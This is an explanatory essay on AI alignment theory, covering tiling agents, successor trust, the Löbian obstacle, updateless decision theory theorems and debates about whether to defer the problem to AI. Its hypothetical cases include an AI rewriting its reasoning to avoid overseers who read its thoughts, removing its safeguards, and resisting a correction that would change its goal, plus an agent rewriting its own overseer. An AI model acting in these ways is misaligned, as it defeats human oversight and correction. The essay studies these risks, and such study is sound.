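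People who defend this research disagree about how exact the eventual theory has to be. Rice and Manheim (2022) sort the arguments for it into four kinds in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. "Highly reliable agent designs" is MIRI's name for the wider programme that includes work on successor trust and decision theory.

The most modest argument, incidental utility, is only that the research helps clarify some questions relevant to safety, not that it is more important than other research. The deconfusion argument is that people are too confused about what agents and reasoning are to have much hope of making a powerful AI safe. Clearer concepts would help builders foresee, recognise and repair faults, and builders may not need exact equations to do this. The argument's proponents compare building AI without such concepts to planning a flight to the Moon without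 calculus.

Precise specification requires a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, so that its makers know how it reasons. Prediction is the most ambitious, because it requires a theory that lets people roughly predict what any agent will do, even one that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim describe the difference in terms of logical quantifiers. Precise specification requires at least one advanced AI that people can understand and predict, while prediction requires this to be possible for every advanced AI.

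MIRI's researchers have mostly argued for deconfusion. Demski has said that people will at some point be able to build agents from the ground up, but he has not claimed to be working towards that. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction, though some critics wrote as if MIRI did. The researcher John Wentworth openly pursues prediction.

The difference affects what a builder could do with the result. Suppose theorists learn exactly how to design a sluice-gate program that preserves its goal, but the company that runs the dam trains a neural network instead because it is cheaper. The theorists' precise specification wouldn't describe that network. To judge it, the company would need either the ambitious predictive theory or concepts clear enough for it to know what to look for.

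Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, objects that clear concepts alone won't get that far. To explain his objection, Rice and Manheim define a precise theory as one that can support at least two levels of abstraction built on top of it, and an imprecise theory as one that can support at most one. Engineers can use Newton's mechanics to reason from forces to girders to a whole bridge. An imprecise insight about ideal agents might inform the design of something very like an ideal agent, but errors would accumulate in moving from that design to a trained network, and from the network to a product. Shah expects theories of rationality always to be imprecise.

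That objection seems stronger against relying on the theory than against having it. A vague but correct idea can help an engineer think of a new test, which then has to be justified independently of the idea. But the objection does limit what people can claim, because a concept that suggests where to look for a fault doesn't justify confidence when nobody finds one.

The opposite worry is that the theory will be too useful. Wei Dai stopped working on decision theory, and one reason he gave was that such research might speed up AI capabilities more than safety. The worry is most serious for precise specification, because a recipe for building an intelligent agent from the ground up is a capability result whatever its purpose.

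### When an agent wants to rewrite itself

The 2025 theorems of Demski and colleagues give a small example of what people can learn from this kind of work. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for people who want to work with him through that research-training programme, describes a plan to start with the simpler case of an agent trusting itself, to clarify how humans can justifiably trust AI. Demski and colleagues list clarifying human trust in AI as one of four uses for tiling theorems.

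An agent may have good reason to rewrite the way it makes decisions. Suppose Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that pays gets ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, and one that refuses gets nothing. Under the two most popular decision theories, an agent that has already seen heads nevertheless refuses, because by then paying is a pure loss. Before the coin flip, such an agent would prefer to turn itself into one that pays, so its way of making decisions does not tile.

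Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. A UDT agent pays the $10. It should therefore not need to rewrite itself to keep a commitment, and Demski and colleagues set out to prove this.

They describe an agent by its policy, a table that lists what it does for each thing it might observe. Some actions are self-modifying, which means that they change other entries in the table. Suppose the sluice-gate program's table says "close the gates" for a high river, but when the river is low the program rewrites that entry to "open the gates". The effective policy is the table that produces the same outward behaviour with no rewriting. It has "open" as the entry for a high river from the beginning, and when the river is low the program only goes through the motions of changing itself. (The effective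 policy has to exist and be unique, so the set-up excludes endless loops of modifications and pairs of modifications whose result depends on which happens first.)

The first assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In other words, what happens to the agent depends on what it does, not on how it came to do it. Some such assumption is necessary, because if agents were punished for staying as they are, any agent would have a reason to change.

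The theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version of UDT that compares whole tables and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. Any table that includes self-modification has an effective policy that produces the same behaviour without it. By Policy Fairness, the two have the same expected utility. This proves that the agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification.

The proof fails if anyone treats the agent differently because of how it thinks. Suppose the people who run the dam read the program's reasoning and shut it down if they find certain thoughts there, even when it sets the gates perfectly. The program could then do better by rewriting its reasoning while setting the gates the same way, so it has a motive to do so. A designer who wants an AI to leave itself alone therefore can't rely on this theorem when overseers act on what they read in the AI's thoughts,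 though they may have excellent reasons for reading them.

A more basic limit is that the theorem hardly involves trust. UDT 1.1 fills in every entry in the table in one calculation, so no earlier agent has to rely on a later one whose choices it can't predict. UDT 1.1 is also impractical as a way to build agents, because with two settings for the gates and 100 possible observations, it would have to compare 2¹⁰⁰ tables, more than 10³⁰. A real agent instead decides what to do when it reaches a situation.

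UDT 1.0 is closer to this. It chooses one entry at a time, picking the action with the highest expected utility while unsure what it will do elsewhere. As a result, it can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine asking an agent to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory of the choice, then telling it that this is the second time and asking it to choose again. The agent knows that it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise.

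Pressing green twice is best. But suppose the agent thinks there is a probability q that its other choice is red, and that its present choice doesn't affect this. Red is then worth 5q dollars on average and green is worth 10(1 − q), so red looks better whenever q is above 2/3. An agent that expects to press red will therefore press red, and its expectation will be correct both times. If it could force its second choice to be green, it would do so in the first round, press green and collect $10. It has good reason not to trust its later self, even though that self has the same goal, uses the same decision rule and makes no calculation errors.

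Demski and colleagues rule out cases like this by adding a condition called Policy Coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each action from that policy must also look at least as good as the action the agent actually takes in the same situation. The button example violates this condition because pressing green twice is the better policy, but to an agent that expects itself to press red, each press of green looks worse on its own.

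With both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did in some situation, and therefore took one. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy, which includes no self-modification, is equally good overall. By Policy Coordination, the action this effective version takes in the same situation must look at least as good as the self-modifying one. This contradicts what we assumed, that the agent strictly prefers the self-modifying action to every action that doesn't self-modify.

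This shows designers that an agent may want to rewrite itself even though its goal is fine and each of its decisions is the best available given its expectations. The fault is in how its decisions fit together, so someone who checked only the goal would miss it. Designers could also turn the button example into a test by giving the system pairs of choices that earn a reward only if both match, then seeing whether it settles on the worse pair or tries to bind its later choice.

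Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with the theorem. They write that the coordination assumption "plays too large a role." The agent trusts itself because the proof assumes it will judge its own decisions to be good, not because of anything in its decision procedure. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable. The theorem therefore mostly restates the question of whether a real agent can trust itself.

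Their next theorem is meant to improve on this. The agent now knows, in the abstract, that it will do whatever the UDT 1.0 rule selects, but as the Vingean principle requires, it doesn't know which action that is. It concludes that it would gain nothing by forcing a particular action on its later self. The theorem needs more assumptions. Each modification may change only one entry in the table and may not set off another modification, and the agent still has to expect its separate choices to fit together. It must also value its best future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

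In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski calls the follow-up paper an incremental improvement on these theorems, which treat self-modification as a special kind of action that always works. He places most of his hope for 2026 in Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which might allow definitions of agency and alignment that still hold when an AI changes how it describes the world. Such definitions could be relevant to the sluice-gate program's trouble with the word "dry".

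Another of Demski's plans, on a second MATS page, deals more directly with human trust. He proposes to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and to ask when the first should trust the second. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it has more time to think. No reasonably simple betting strategy can make unlimited money from these probabilities, though they may be imperfect. The model suits the question because people also have to judge AI before they have finished working out their beliefs.

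### Would the theory describe a real system?

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the most detailed case against relying on this kind of theory. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they had some description of what it was doing that made them confident in it. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide such a description.

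The nearest existing examples were not encouraging. Dewey had found no case in which anyone used a complete, axiomatic theory of reasoning to explain, predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI had been around for years, and two accomplished researchers told him that it inspired their work, but MIRI was hoping for much more than that. Such theories were also extremely hard to connect to the best systems of the day. Few AI researchers outside MIRI had become strong advocates of this research, and even some whom Dewey considered thoughtful about the risks had not.

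Dewey put the chance that mature theory would significantly help at about 20% if people did relatively little other alignment research. Since they would presumably do other research, he lowered his estimate of the chance that the theory would be very helpful to about 10%. These were one well-informed person's judgements, and he expected some of what he had written to turn out wrong.

The other research Dewey had in mind would train AI to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. If people would endorse every step in the AI's reasoning, it could reach a terrible decision only through a chain of steps they would endorse. The AI would not have to imitate people perfectly, because even a system with a vague idea of what people want would know to ask before doing something drastic. He also hoped such systems could learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and act more cautiously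 in them.

Soares replied that AI seems like a subject where basic theory is useful, as Bayesian probability and Judea Pearl's work on causation had already been. A small early design choice can also cause trouble for decades. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start, and programmers are still dealing with the resulting security holes. Soares wanted designers to rely less on guesswork when making such choices, but he did not think AI code had to be bug-free or provably safe.

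Dewey asked which particular failures the research would prevent. According to Rice and Manheim, Soares answered that it should help "in a gestalt way with many different known failure modes". For instance, a better understanding of how an agent reasons about what would happen if it acted differently should help people understand the first advanced AI systems in general. That understanding would make people better able to deal with deception, unstable goals and several other problems.

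It is hard to know what would count against this, because a theory that helps a little with everything can always be given credit later. Dewey's request for one example from a real system was fair, and the tiling theorems have not provided one. Demski and colleagues themselves say that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice. The button problem might become an example if someone found a trained system that tried to bind its later choices for the reason the theorem gives.

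Dewey was also right about which systems would matter. He thought that AI arriving soon would probably resemble the machine learning of 2017 more than anything in MIRI's formalisms, and today's leading models are neural networks that learned from human writing and human feedback. His reason for confidence is weaker now, because developers also train models by rewarding correct final answers, which can reinforce reasoning that no person has endorsed. A model trained this way may still be safe, but the argument from approved steps no longer shows that it is.

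### Confidence from tests

Developers in 2026 justify confidence in their models mainly by testing them. A company that releases a major model usually publishes a system card, which reports how the model did on tests of dangerous abilities, how it responded when people tried to make it misbehave, and how it acted in simulated work. Some cards also describe attempts to interpret the network's internal workings. The company then argues, without using any theory of successor trust, that the model and its safeguards together are safe enough for a particular use.

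This is a serious alternative to the understanding view, and a reasonable one for many purposes. Tests apply to the system people have built, which may not meet a theorem's assumptions. They can also expose a fault that no theorist imagined. If the sluice-gate program has managed the river safely for ten years, with an engineer ready to take over, most towns would sensibly prefer that record to a proof about an idealised gatekeeper.

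Soares and Fallenstein argued that even extensive testing is not enough for a smarter-than-human AI if people have only a gut feeling that the system will keep working outside the tests. They described a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used an automated search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. It produced the output the experimenters had asked for, so it would have passed a test of that output. Somebody had to find out how the circuit worked to see that it might fail in a room without computers.

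An intelligent system can widen the gap, because it may notice that people rely on a pattern in its behaviour and deliberately break that pattern. Demski gives this on the first MATS page as a reason why observations of intelligent agents are harder to generalise. He adds that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for its safety. A system card contains such an argument, stated or not, and one premise is that the model will behave in use as it did in the tests.

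That premise is weakest for successors. A test can show what an AI does next, or what its successor does over the following month. But Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because some of the consequences are always still to come. The engineers at the dam have the same problem. After ten dry years, they know that the program has kept its goal through every rewrite so far, but to trust the next rewrite they need a reason to think that whatever preserved the goal is still there.

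## Telling the two views apart

The obstacle view and the understanding view often justify the same research, so it is easy to hold one while arguing for the other. The difference shows in imaginary cases where an AI's problem gets solved but people learn nothing, or where people learn something but the problem remains unsolved.

### Four imaginary cases

Suppose that every capable AI solves successor trust correctly and never tells anyone how. The sluice-gate program rewrites itself for a century, every version keeps the goal of the one before, and no engineer finds out why. On the obstacle view, nothing is lost, because the research turned out to be unnecessary. On the understanding view, people never get the understanding they wanted from the research. A program whose goal is to flood the town would preserve that goal just as well, so an unexplained solution doesn't help the engineers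 find out which program they have. They would also have been just as willing to switch the program on if the solution were going to fail, because they couldn't have told the difference that day. In its technical agenda, MIRI concentrates on designs that can be aligned with *some* end goal, but it also asks for a "solid formal understanding of why that confidence is justified."

Suppose no real AI ever runs into the Löbian obstacle, because nobody builds agents that act only on proofs. On the obstacle view, the work on that obstacle was wasted, though other parts of successor-trust theory might still be needed if goals drift for other reasons. On the understanding view, the work was wasted only if people learned nothing from it that applies elsewhere.

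This is close to what has happened. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski said he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilistic agents seemed strong enough and relied on less suspicious solutions. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove every action safe, and he would then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly false.

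The Vingean principle still mattered in work that avoided the Löbian obstacle. Logic had well-developed tools for self-reference, but probability theory did not, so at first probabilistic agents could not have proper beliefs about themselves. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed the missing tools in research for MIRI. One of these, the reflective oracle, lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. But an agent with this power can foresee everything its successor will do, so it never has to trust a successor it can't predict. Demski therefore doesn't count results based on these oracles as solutions. His objection applies a requirement from the work on proofs to an approach that avoids Löb's theorem altogether.

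Löb's theorem, which stops a parent from approving its successor, can also help programs cooperate. Suppose two programs control gates on the same river and can read each other's code. Each holds back water if it finds a proof in T that both will. Let φ be "both hold back water". From the code, T proves □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ, and both programs hold back water. Demski hopes to replace Löb's theorem in such arguments with Payor's Lemma, by which a theory that proves □(□φ → φ) → φ also proves φ. The lemma's proof needs no self-referential sentence, and he hopes the lemma will make this kind of cooperation more robust.

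In another case, a complete and correct theory of successor trust exists, but only an AI can follow it. This is a success on the obstacle view, because the AI can use the theory, but a failure on the understanding view. Even if engineers knew the theory was correct, they could not tell from a theorem's conclusion alone whether it covered their program, because a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. For example, the proof that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself assumes that the agent's decisions are already consistent with one another. Demski also told a commenter that he hoped for safety criteria that researchers could reach some consensus on and that could be adopted in commercial AI, perhaps through regulation. Researchers could hardly agree on a criterion that none of them could read, and a regulator would have to rely on an AI to judge whether a product met it.

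Finally, suppose people learn which assumptions fail but never reach a solution. On the obstacle view, this achieves little because the AI still has no solution, though it might persuade someone not to let an AI rewrite itself. On the understanding view, it is a partial success, since engineers who know that an argument fails will not rely on it.

The research so far looks much like this last case. Demski and colleagues give an earlier version of one of their theorems about UDT 1.0, the decision rule that chooses one action at a time. The earlier version assumes that learning one of the agent's choices never changes which of its other choices is best. That assumption is false in the game with the red and green buttons, whatever the agent expects, because the agent earns money only if both presses match, so the best press is always the one that matches the other. The revised version requires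 only that the best choice taken by itself also belongs to the best pair. An agent in the button game meets this condition if it thinks the other press is less than two-thirds likely to be red. The revision therefore allows choices to depend on each other, but still excludes an agent that expects the worse pair, two red presses.

More fundamentally, UDT relies on commitments made in advance. An agent that hasn't finished thinking can have almost any early beliefs, so its commitments would be arbitrary.

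Demski and colleagues illustrate what they would like instead with a variant of the coin game, in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. The coin now has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do after exactly those flips, the agent should use them to estimate the probability p of heads and hand over the $10 if 100(1 − p) > 10p, which means p is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which flips it saw, because being willing to pay after any set of flips raises its chance of getting the $100 on tails.

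So the agent should use evidence in one game and ignore it in the other. Demski and colleagues want it to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but they don't yet know how to achieve this. Part of the problem is that it isn't clear what an agent has observed when it has only thought for longer.

The two views give different verdicts in all four cases:

| Imaginary case | Obstacle view | Understanding view |
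|---|---|---|
| Every capable AI solves successor trust silently | Nothing is lost | People still cannot justify their confidence |
| No real AI meets the Löbian obstacle | Work on that obstacle was wasted | Worthwhile if the ideas apply elsewhere |
| Only an AI can follow the complete theory | Success | Failure |
| People learn which assumptions fail but find no solution | Little gained | Partial success |

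### Holding both views

Someone can hold both views without contradiction, because the same theorem could help an AI keep its goal and could also show its builders why it will.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that when they discuss initial and successor agents, they don't mean only the narrow problem people now face of aiming a successor. They describe a successor that has to act in situations the initial agent can't understand, and respect the initial agent's goals even though it can see that agent is inconsistent. That description fits people and their first very capable AI at least as well as it fits an AI and its next version.

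A researcher who holds both views still has to choose what to work on. The area with the clearest open problems concerns agents that are uncertain about the results of their own computations. Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that he could imagine people solving it entirely without learning much about when humans can trust AI. His intuition was that the area mainly addresses trust between AIs whose values are fixed precisely.

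People may be unsure of their values or disagree about them. If half a town wants the lower fields flooded each spring for the sake of the soil, a program that perfectly preserves the goal "keep everything dry" is preserving a goal that half the town rejects. Demski wants to extend the theory to people who are unsure of their own values, to groups whose members disagree, and to cases where people and AI describe the world in different terms. Research that only helped AI systems preserve a goal could leave out all three.

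### Who trusts whom

Demski and colleagues describe four applications for tiling theorems, which differ in who trusts whom. They add that trust, which here means not preferring to modify the other agent, only makes sense relative to a particular set of possible modifications. For example, engineers might not want to change how a program forecasts rain but still want to add an off switch.

Applying this research to an AI's trust in another AI, or in its own later self, is meant to preserve desirable properties, so this application mainly serves the weak form of the obstacle view. It also matters to a designer who never plans to let an AI modify itself. Demski wrote that if an AI would remove its safeguards given the chance, "we are effectively in a fight with it" and have to avoid ever giving it that chance.

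The agent-to-agent application uses tiling as a test of rationality. Suppose a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that an agent will take that box and leave an open one containing $1,000. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already settled. But before the prediction, an agent that follows this theory would prefer to turn itself into one that takes only the closed box. The theory therefore recommends its own replacement, which makes it in some sense inconsistent. This application mostly supports the understanding view, because people learn from it which accounts of good reasoning have this flaw, though it may also bear on how powerful AI systems would coordinate.

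In the human-to-AI application, people have to decide whether to trust an AI. Demski and colleagues call this "perhaps, even more important" than trust between AIs. They explain that trust between AIs helps preserve good properties, whereas the human case helps people work out which properties are good. They ask whether people would have cause to wish that an AI had been built differently. This is almost exactly the understanding view, but the trust has to be *justified*, because people who have been fooled may not want to modify an AI either. Demski's recent plans lean further towards this view. On his MATS page, he says he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modelling something closer to what happens in the leading AI companies.

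The last application is an AI's trust in people. It bears on corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. If the engineers come to switch off the sluice-gate program, it should not try to stop them, encourage them or manipulate their decision in any other way. This application fits both views, because an AI might lose this willingness as it changes, and people who rely on an off switch need a reason to think it won't.

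### An AI's self-trust as a premise

In a discussion of "anti-slop interventions", ideas for stopping AI from producing research that looks good but is wrong, Demski explained how the AI's problem fits into the human one. The commenter Towards_Keeperhood thought the goal of tiling-agent research was partly to have an AI solve its own alignment problem (*All of Towards_Keeperhood's Comments + Replies*). Demski disagreed, replying that the central aim was to understand when one agent can justifiably trust another.

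He gave two reasons why that matters. An AI that can't justifiably trust itself may have a motive to modify itself in ways that remove safety guarantees, so tiling is a precondition for many safety arguments. Perhaps more importantly, if people understood when they could justifiably trust an AI, they would have a formal target for alignment.

The first reason starts with a fact about the AI but ends with something people need, which is grounds for believing the AI will stay safe. Suppose the engineers argue that the town is safe because the program closes the gates whenever the river is high and will keep doing so. Tests can support the claim that it closes the gates when the river is high. The claim that it will keep doing so depends on the premise that the program won't try to change this rule, in itself or in a successor. If the program can't justifiably trust itself, it may try to change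 something, and the engineers can't assume it will leave the rule alone.

This is a mixed position. The danger is the same as in the weak form of the obstacle view, but it matters here because people can't complete their own argument without dealing with it. If the program solved the problem for itself without the engineers knowing, the premise would be true, but they would have no grounds for asserting it.

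The trust has to be justified because mistaken trust might not last. A program that wrongly trusts itself has no reason to change anything until it notices the mistake, and a more capable successor is more likely to notice. Demski and colleagues also think it generally implausible that a desirable property tiles in isolation. An argument that the gate-closing rule will last holds only if other properties last too, such as how the program forms beliefs and makes decisions. The engineers therefore have to understand much more of the design than the rule itself.

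Demski claims that a potential motive exists, which is weaker than a prediction. An agent in the button game may want to force its next press to be green, which endangers nobody. But showing that some changes are harmless isn't enough for a safety argument, which also has to rule out the harmful ones.

Towards_Keeperhood accepted Demski's account as the better one, but suggested that the original idea still had some merit because the AI itself would search for changes that preserve its alignment. That is true and compatible with the understanding view. An AI can search for successors that meet a criterion, provided that people understand why they should trust a successor that meets it.

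### Keeping one level fixed

Designers might avoid the problem by never letting an AI change the part of itself that governs its other changes. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Towards_Keeperhood proposed something like this: an AI whose learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level", general enough that what the AI learns can become very powerful. The sluice-gate program, for example, could learn new ways to forecast floods and plan ahead, but not new ways to learn. Towards_Keeperhood thought this might make it easier to argue that the AI would end up with desirable properties. They counted current deep learning as a clear example of a system that does not fully improve itself.

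Demski asked how anyone would become confident that such a system was not fully self-improving. Towards_Keeperhood suggested arguments about what the learning process converges to if it runs for long enough. Demski replied that interesting learning systems would take too long to converge. In his view, if people don't know what algorithm the system has learned, they can't rule out "inner agents which have opinions about recursive self-improvement." Without any edit to the fixed learning algorithm, the program might learn a planner that has its own goals and builds a successor on another computer, where the designers' fixed level does not exist.

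Towards_Keeperhood answered that good enough guarantees would show that any badly aligned parts were too limited and contained to do this, but thought that people were still far from competent enough to design training that provided such guarantees.

Despite Demski's objection, a fixed level can still remove some opportunities for harmful changes, and it spares the AI from having to justify replacing its own learning algorithm. If it worked perfectly, it would deliberately produce the second imaginary case, because no AI would meet the Löbian obstacle. But people would still need a reason to believe that the fixed level constrains whatever the system learns, and that is a question about human trust in AI.

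### Somewhere to start

Some of the research had a third motive, which doesn't depend on either view. A comment on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* argues that a crisply stated difficulty is rare and valuable, and that people learn more by working on a problem in a form where they can check whether a proof goes through than from purely verbal arguments and intuition. The commenter concedes that it is neither obvious nor certain that work on the Löbian problem brings anyone closer to building an AI with good goals, but says that "everything has to start somewhere". The comment also allows that people who can build such an AI might resolve the problem as a side effect of something else.

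This is a reason for choosing a first problem, and it doesn't settle what a finished theory would be for. It also makes the Löbian obstacle easier to give up, since a starting point succeeds if it leads to a better question. Demski's move to probabilistic agents is some evidence that this one did. A crisp problem also makes it easier for others to join in. In 2024, Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and still was, and he told Towards_Keeperhood that he had set out several subgoals people could approach as mathematics. He added that new tiling theorems would still need new ideas, which take philosophical skill to find.

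## Deferral under the obstacle view

If an AI will need a theory of successor trust to improve itself or keep its goals, perhaps people can let it work out the theory when it needs to. Wei Dai suggested this to Fallenstein in the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Fallenstein thought that people have no built-in solution to the Löbian obstacle but could build an AI that has one. Dai pointed out that, if so, a mind without a solution can produce another mind that shares its values and has a solution. He asked why people couldn't then build a first AI with good goals and no solution, and rely on it to solve the problem while it designs the next one.

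The case for doing this has four premises:

1. What is missing is an ability of the AI.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will have that ability and a reason to use it.
3. It will solve the problem before the lack of a solution does harm.
4. Its solution will preserve what people care about.

### An ability that capable AI will have

On the strong form of the obstacle view, an AI without a solution can't improve itself, so it plainly lacks an ability. On the weak form, it lacks the ability to tell which rewrites will leave its goal intact. Either way, it seems reasonable to expect a more capable AI to do better.

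In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) separates shortcomings that a self-improving AI will probably correct from those it won't. If an AI has trouble with general relativity or can't beat a human at poker, we can expect the fault to disappear as the AI understands the world better. If it wants paperclips instead of human flourishing, greater understanding gives it no reason to change. Finding a valid argument that a successor will keep its parent's goal is more like learning general relativity than like having the right goal in the first place.

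In the third footnote of their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave a reason to expect the ability. People are computable, meaning that a computer could in principle do whatever a human brain does. So any way people have of getting past Gödelian difficulties, which are limits on what a formal system can prove about itself, should presumably be available to an AI too. This doesn't show that people already have a way past the Löbian obstacle, which is one such difficulty, but it also applies to any way they might discover later. If a group of mathematicians could solve successor trust in ten years, some program could solve it too.

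Yudkowsky conceded in the 2013 thread that other work on AI might produce the solution as a side effect. Steinhardt expected the same for most of MIRI's problems, which he thought would have to be solved to build any AI.

Dai's argument for this starts with a proof-based AI that will have the option of blowing up the Earth tomorrow. It can't prove that its own proof system is consistent, so it can't rule out that tomorrow it will "prove" that blowing up the Earth is best. It therefore can't decide whether to switch itself off today. An AI with this problem can't carry out even simple plans, so anyone who builds a successful AI must have solved it somehow. Dai asked why the same solution wouldn't work for self-modification.

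Fallenstein replied that evolution had to solve the planning problem for humans, but not with extremely high reliability. A person who expects to go to work tomorrow will be right often enough. That level of reliability may be far too low for an AI that rewrites itself a billion times, if each rewrite brings a new risk.

Nick Beckstead also argued that evolution and culture produced people who can change how they think without being blocked by Löb's theorem, so he expected AI developers to produce machines that can too. Someone objected that the same argument would dismiss formal logic, since evolution produced good reasoners who had no formal system. Beckstead replied that he was claiming only that either AI will never need a solution or ordinary development will supply one, by whatever method. That is quite plausible, but ordinary development could include a lot of trial and error, and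 the errors matter here.

An AI also needs a reason to use its ability. An agent that judges its options by its present goal will usually want its later versions to share that goal, because this makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he knows he would then kill people. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) present a possible exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*.

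Another commenter asked what would happen if people gave the problem to an AI. An agent that chooses its successor by the consequences will also consider that successor's own successors. Even if it reasons only in PA, it can see that a series of successors with ever weaker theories ends badly, so it has reason to build something that avoids this. The commenter called what it would build "a mystery". On the obstacle view, this uncertainty doesn't matter as long as the result works.

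### Whether it comes in time

An AI might gain the power to rewrite itself before it can judge its rewrites well. A bad rewrite could then do irreversible damage before the AI solves that problem.

A commenter compared self-modification to taking a drug one has just invented. The drug might cure depression by removing the ability to feel desire, leaving the person with no desire to reverse the effect. A rewrite that changes an AI's goal is similar, because the new version judges the change by its new goal.

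Fallenstein described a case in which the AI survives the dangerous period. It occasionally starts "wireheading", or giving itself reward signals without doing its job, so its operators repair it every 50,000 rewrites or so until it works out a solution and no longer needs them. They can do this because wireheading is easy to notice. If the sluice-gate program stopped moving the gates, somebody would soon call an engineer, but a slight shift in its definition of a dry town might go unnoticed for years.

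Fallenstein also doubted that deferral would save time. The argument assumes that people would need years of research to solve the problem, with each step depending on the last, and that building the solution into a new AI is much easier than adding it to a finished design. The first AI would then save time only if it were much better than its makers at designing AI before it first rewrote itself. Fallenstein expected self-improvement to begin at or below the makers' level. An AI at that level might still think much faster than they do, which would weaken the argument, but redesigning a finished system would still take extra work. Deferral would also restrict the first design, because the makers couldn't use mathematical logic in the straightforward way when the AI reasons about its successor.

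Jonah Sinick, a mathematician in the thread, suggested first building a limited AI to solve the problem. This order is safer, but only if developers follow it. Robeyns and colleagues have already let their coding agent rewrite its own overseer without any such solution. Little was at stake in that experiment, but it shows that developers won't necessarily wait.

### Two programs with the same solution

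If an AI finds a correct solution in time, it can keep its goal through any number of rewrites of itself, but the same solution would work for an AI with a different goal.

Imagine two sluice-gate programs for a town of 1,000 houses. Program A has the intended goal of keeping as many of the houses dry as possible. Program B is identical except that its goal counts only 990 houses, because its engineers used an old map that leaves out ten new houses on the far bank. The correct solution to successor trust is the same for both programs.

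At first, each program has only one way to handle a severe flood, which is to open the gates gradually. This floods two houses on the old map and none of the new ones. The programs behave identically, and after ten years they have the same excellent record.

Each program now designs a more capable successor and has to decide which houses the successor should count. Program B can't predict what plans its successor will find. But it can reason that a successor that counts the same 990 houses will choose the best plan for them, while one that counts all 1,000 might sacrifice some of the 990 to save the other ten. By Program B's goal, the first successor is at least as good and may be better. Program A reasons the same way about all 1,000 houses. Both programs apply the theory correctly, and each builds a successor that shares its goal.

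The new versions then discover that they can divert a flood across the far bank:

| Plan | Houses flooded on the old map | New houses flooded | Program A's count | Program B's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gates gradually | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Divert across the far bank | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |

Program A's successor opens the gates gradually, while Program B's successor floods the far bank. B's successor has the same reason to leave the ten houses out when it designs the next version, and so does every later version. If the engineers bring a new map, the program can calculate that accepting the correction will mean losing one more of the houses it counts in every severe flood. A better method of preserving its goal makes the error harder to remove.

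Without the solution, Program B's goal might have drifted. Drift would probably not have corrected it, because few of the many ways a goal can change would add exactly the ten missing houses. But a program whose goal keeps changing may behave oddly enough for someone to investigate, whereas one that preserves a slightly wrong goal can run for years without doing anything that prompts an investigation.

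Fallenstein had a more drastic version of this in mind when replying to Dai. An AI that solved the problem for itself might get through an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, and "then paperclip the universe." The eventual superintelligence would have whatever values the AI had when it found the solution. Starting with the right goals is therefore not enough if the AI rewrites itself many times before solving the problem. Program A might lose track of the ten houses during those early rewrites and then solve successor trust, so that its later versions would also lack that goal.

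A solution that people worked out would preserve a wrong goal just as reliably. The advantage of having it in advance is that people could examine the goal before making it permanent. Under deferral, the AI may make the goal permanent whenever it becomes clever enough to do so.

### What else gets carried forward

People may also care about traits that are not part of the AI's goal. *Reflective stability*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan it considers good enough. Suppose a sluice-gate program stops looking once it has a plan with a 99% chance of keeping the town dry. The engineers may value this restraint, because the program won't seize control of the next dam upstream to gain another 0.9%. But the program may approve a successor that always seeks the highest possible chance, since it calculates that the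 successor would also meet the 99% standard. The successor would still have the goal of keeping the town dry, but without the restraint the engineers valued.

Other traits may survive against people's wishes, because an AI's own solution will depend on the standards it starts with. Yudkowsky points out that different ways of making decisions can each be stable, so people can't rely on an AI to correct a decision theory that leads to behaviour they don't want. The same goes for its priors, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. An agent whose priors make it give in to wildly improbable threats may build successors that do the same.

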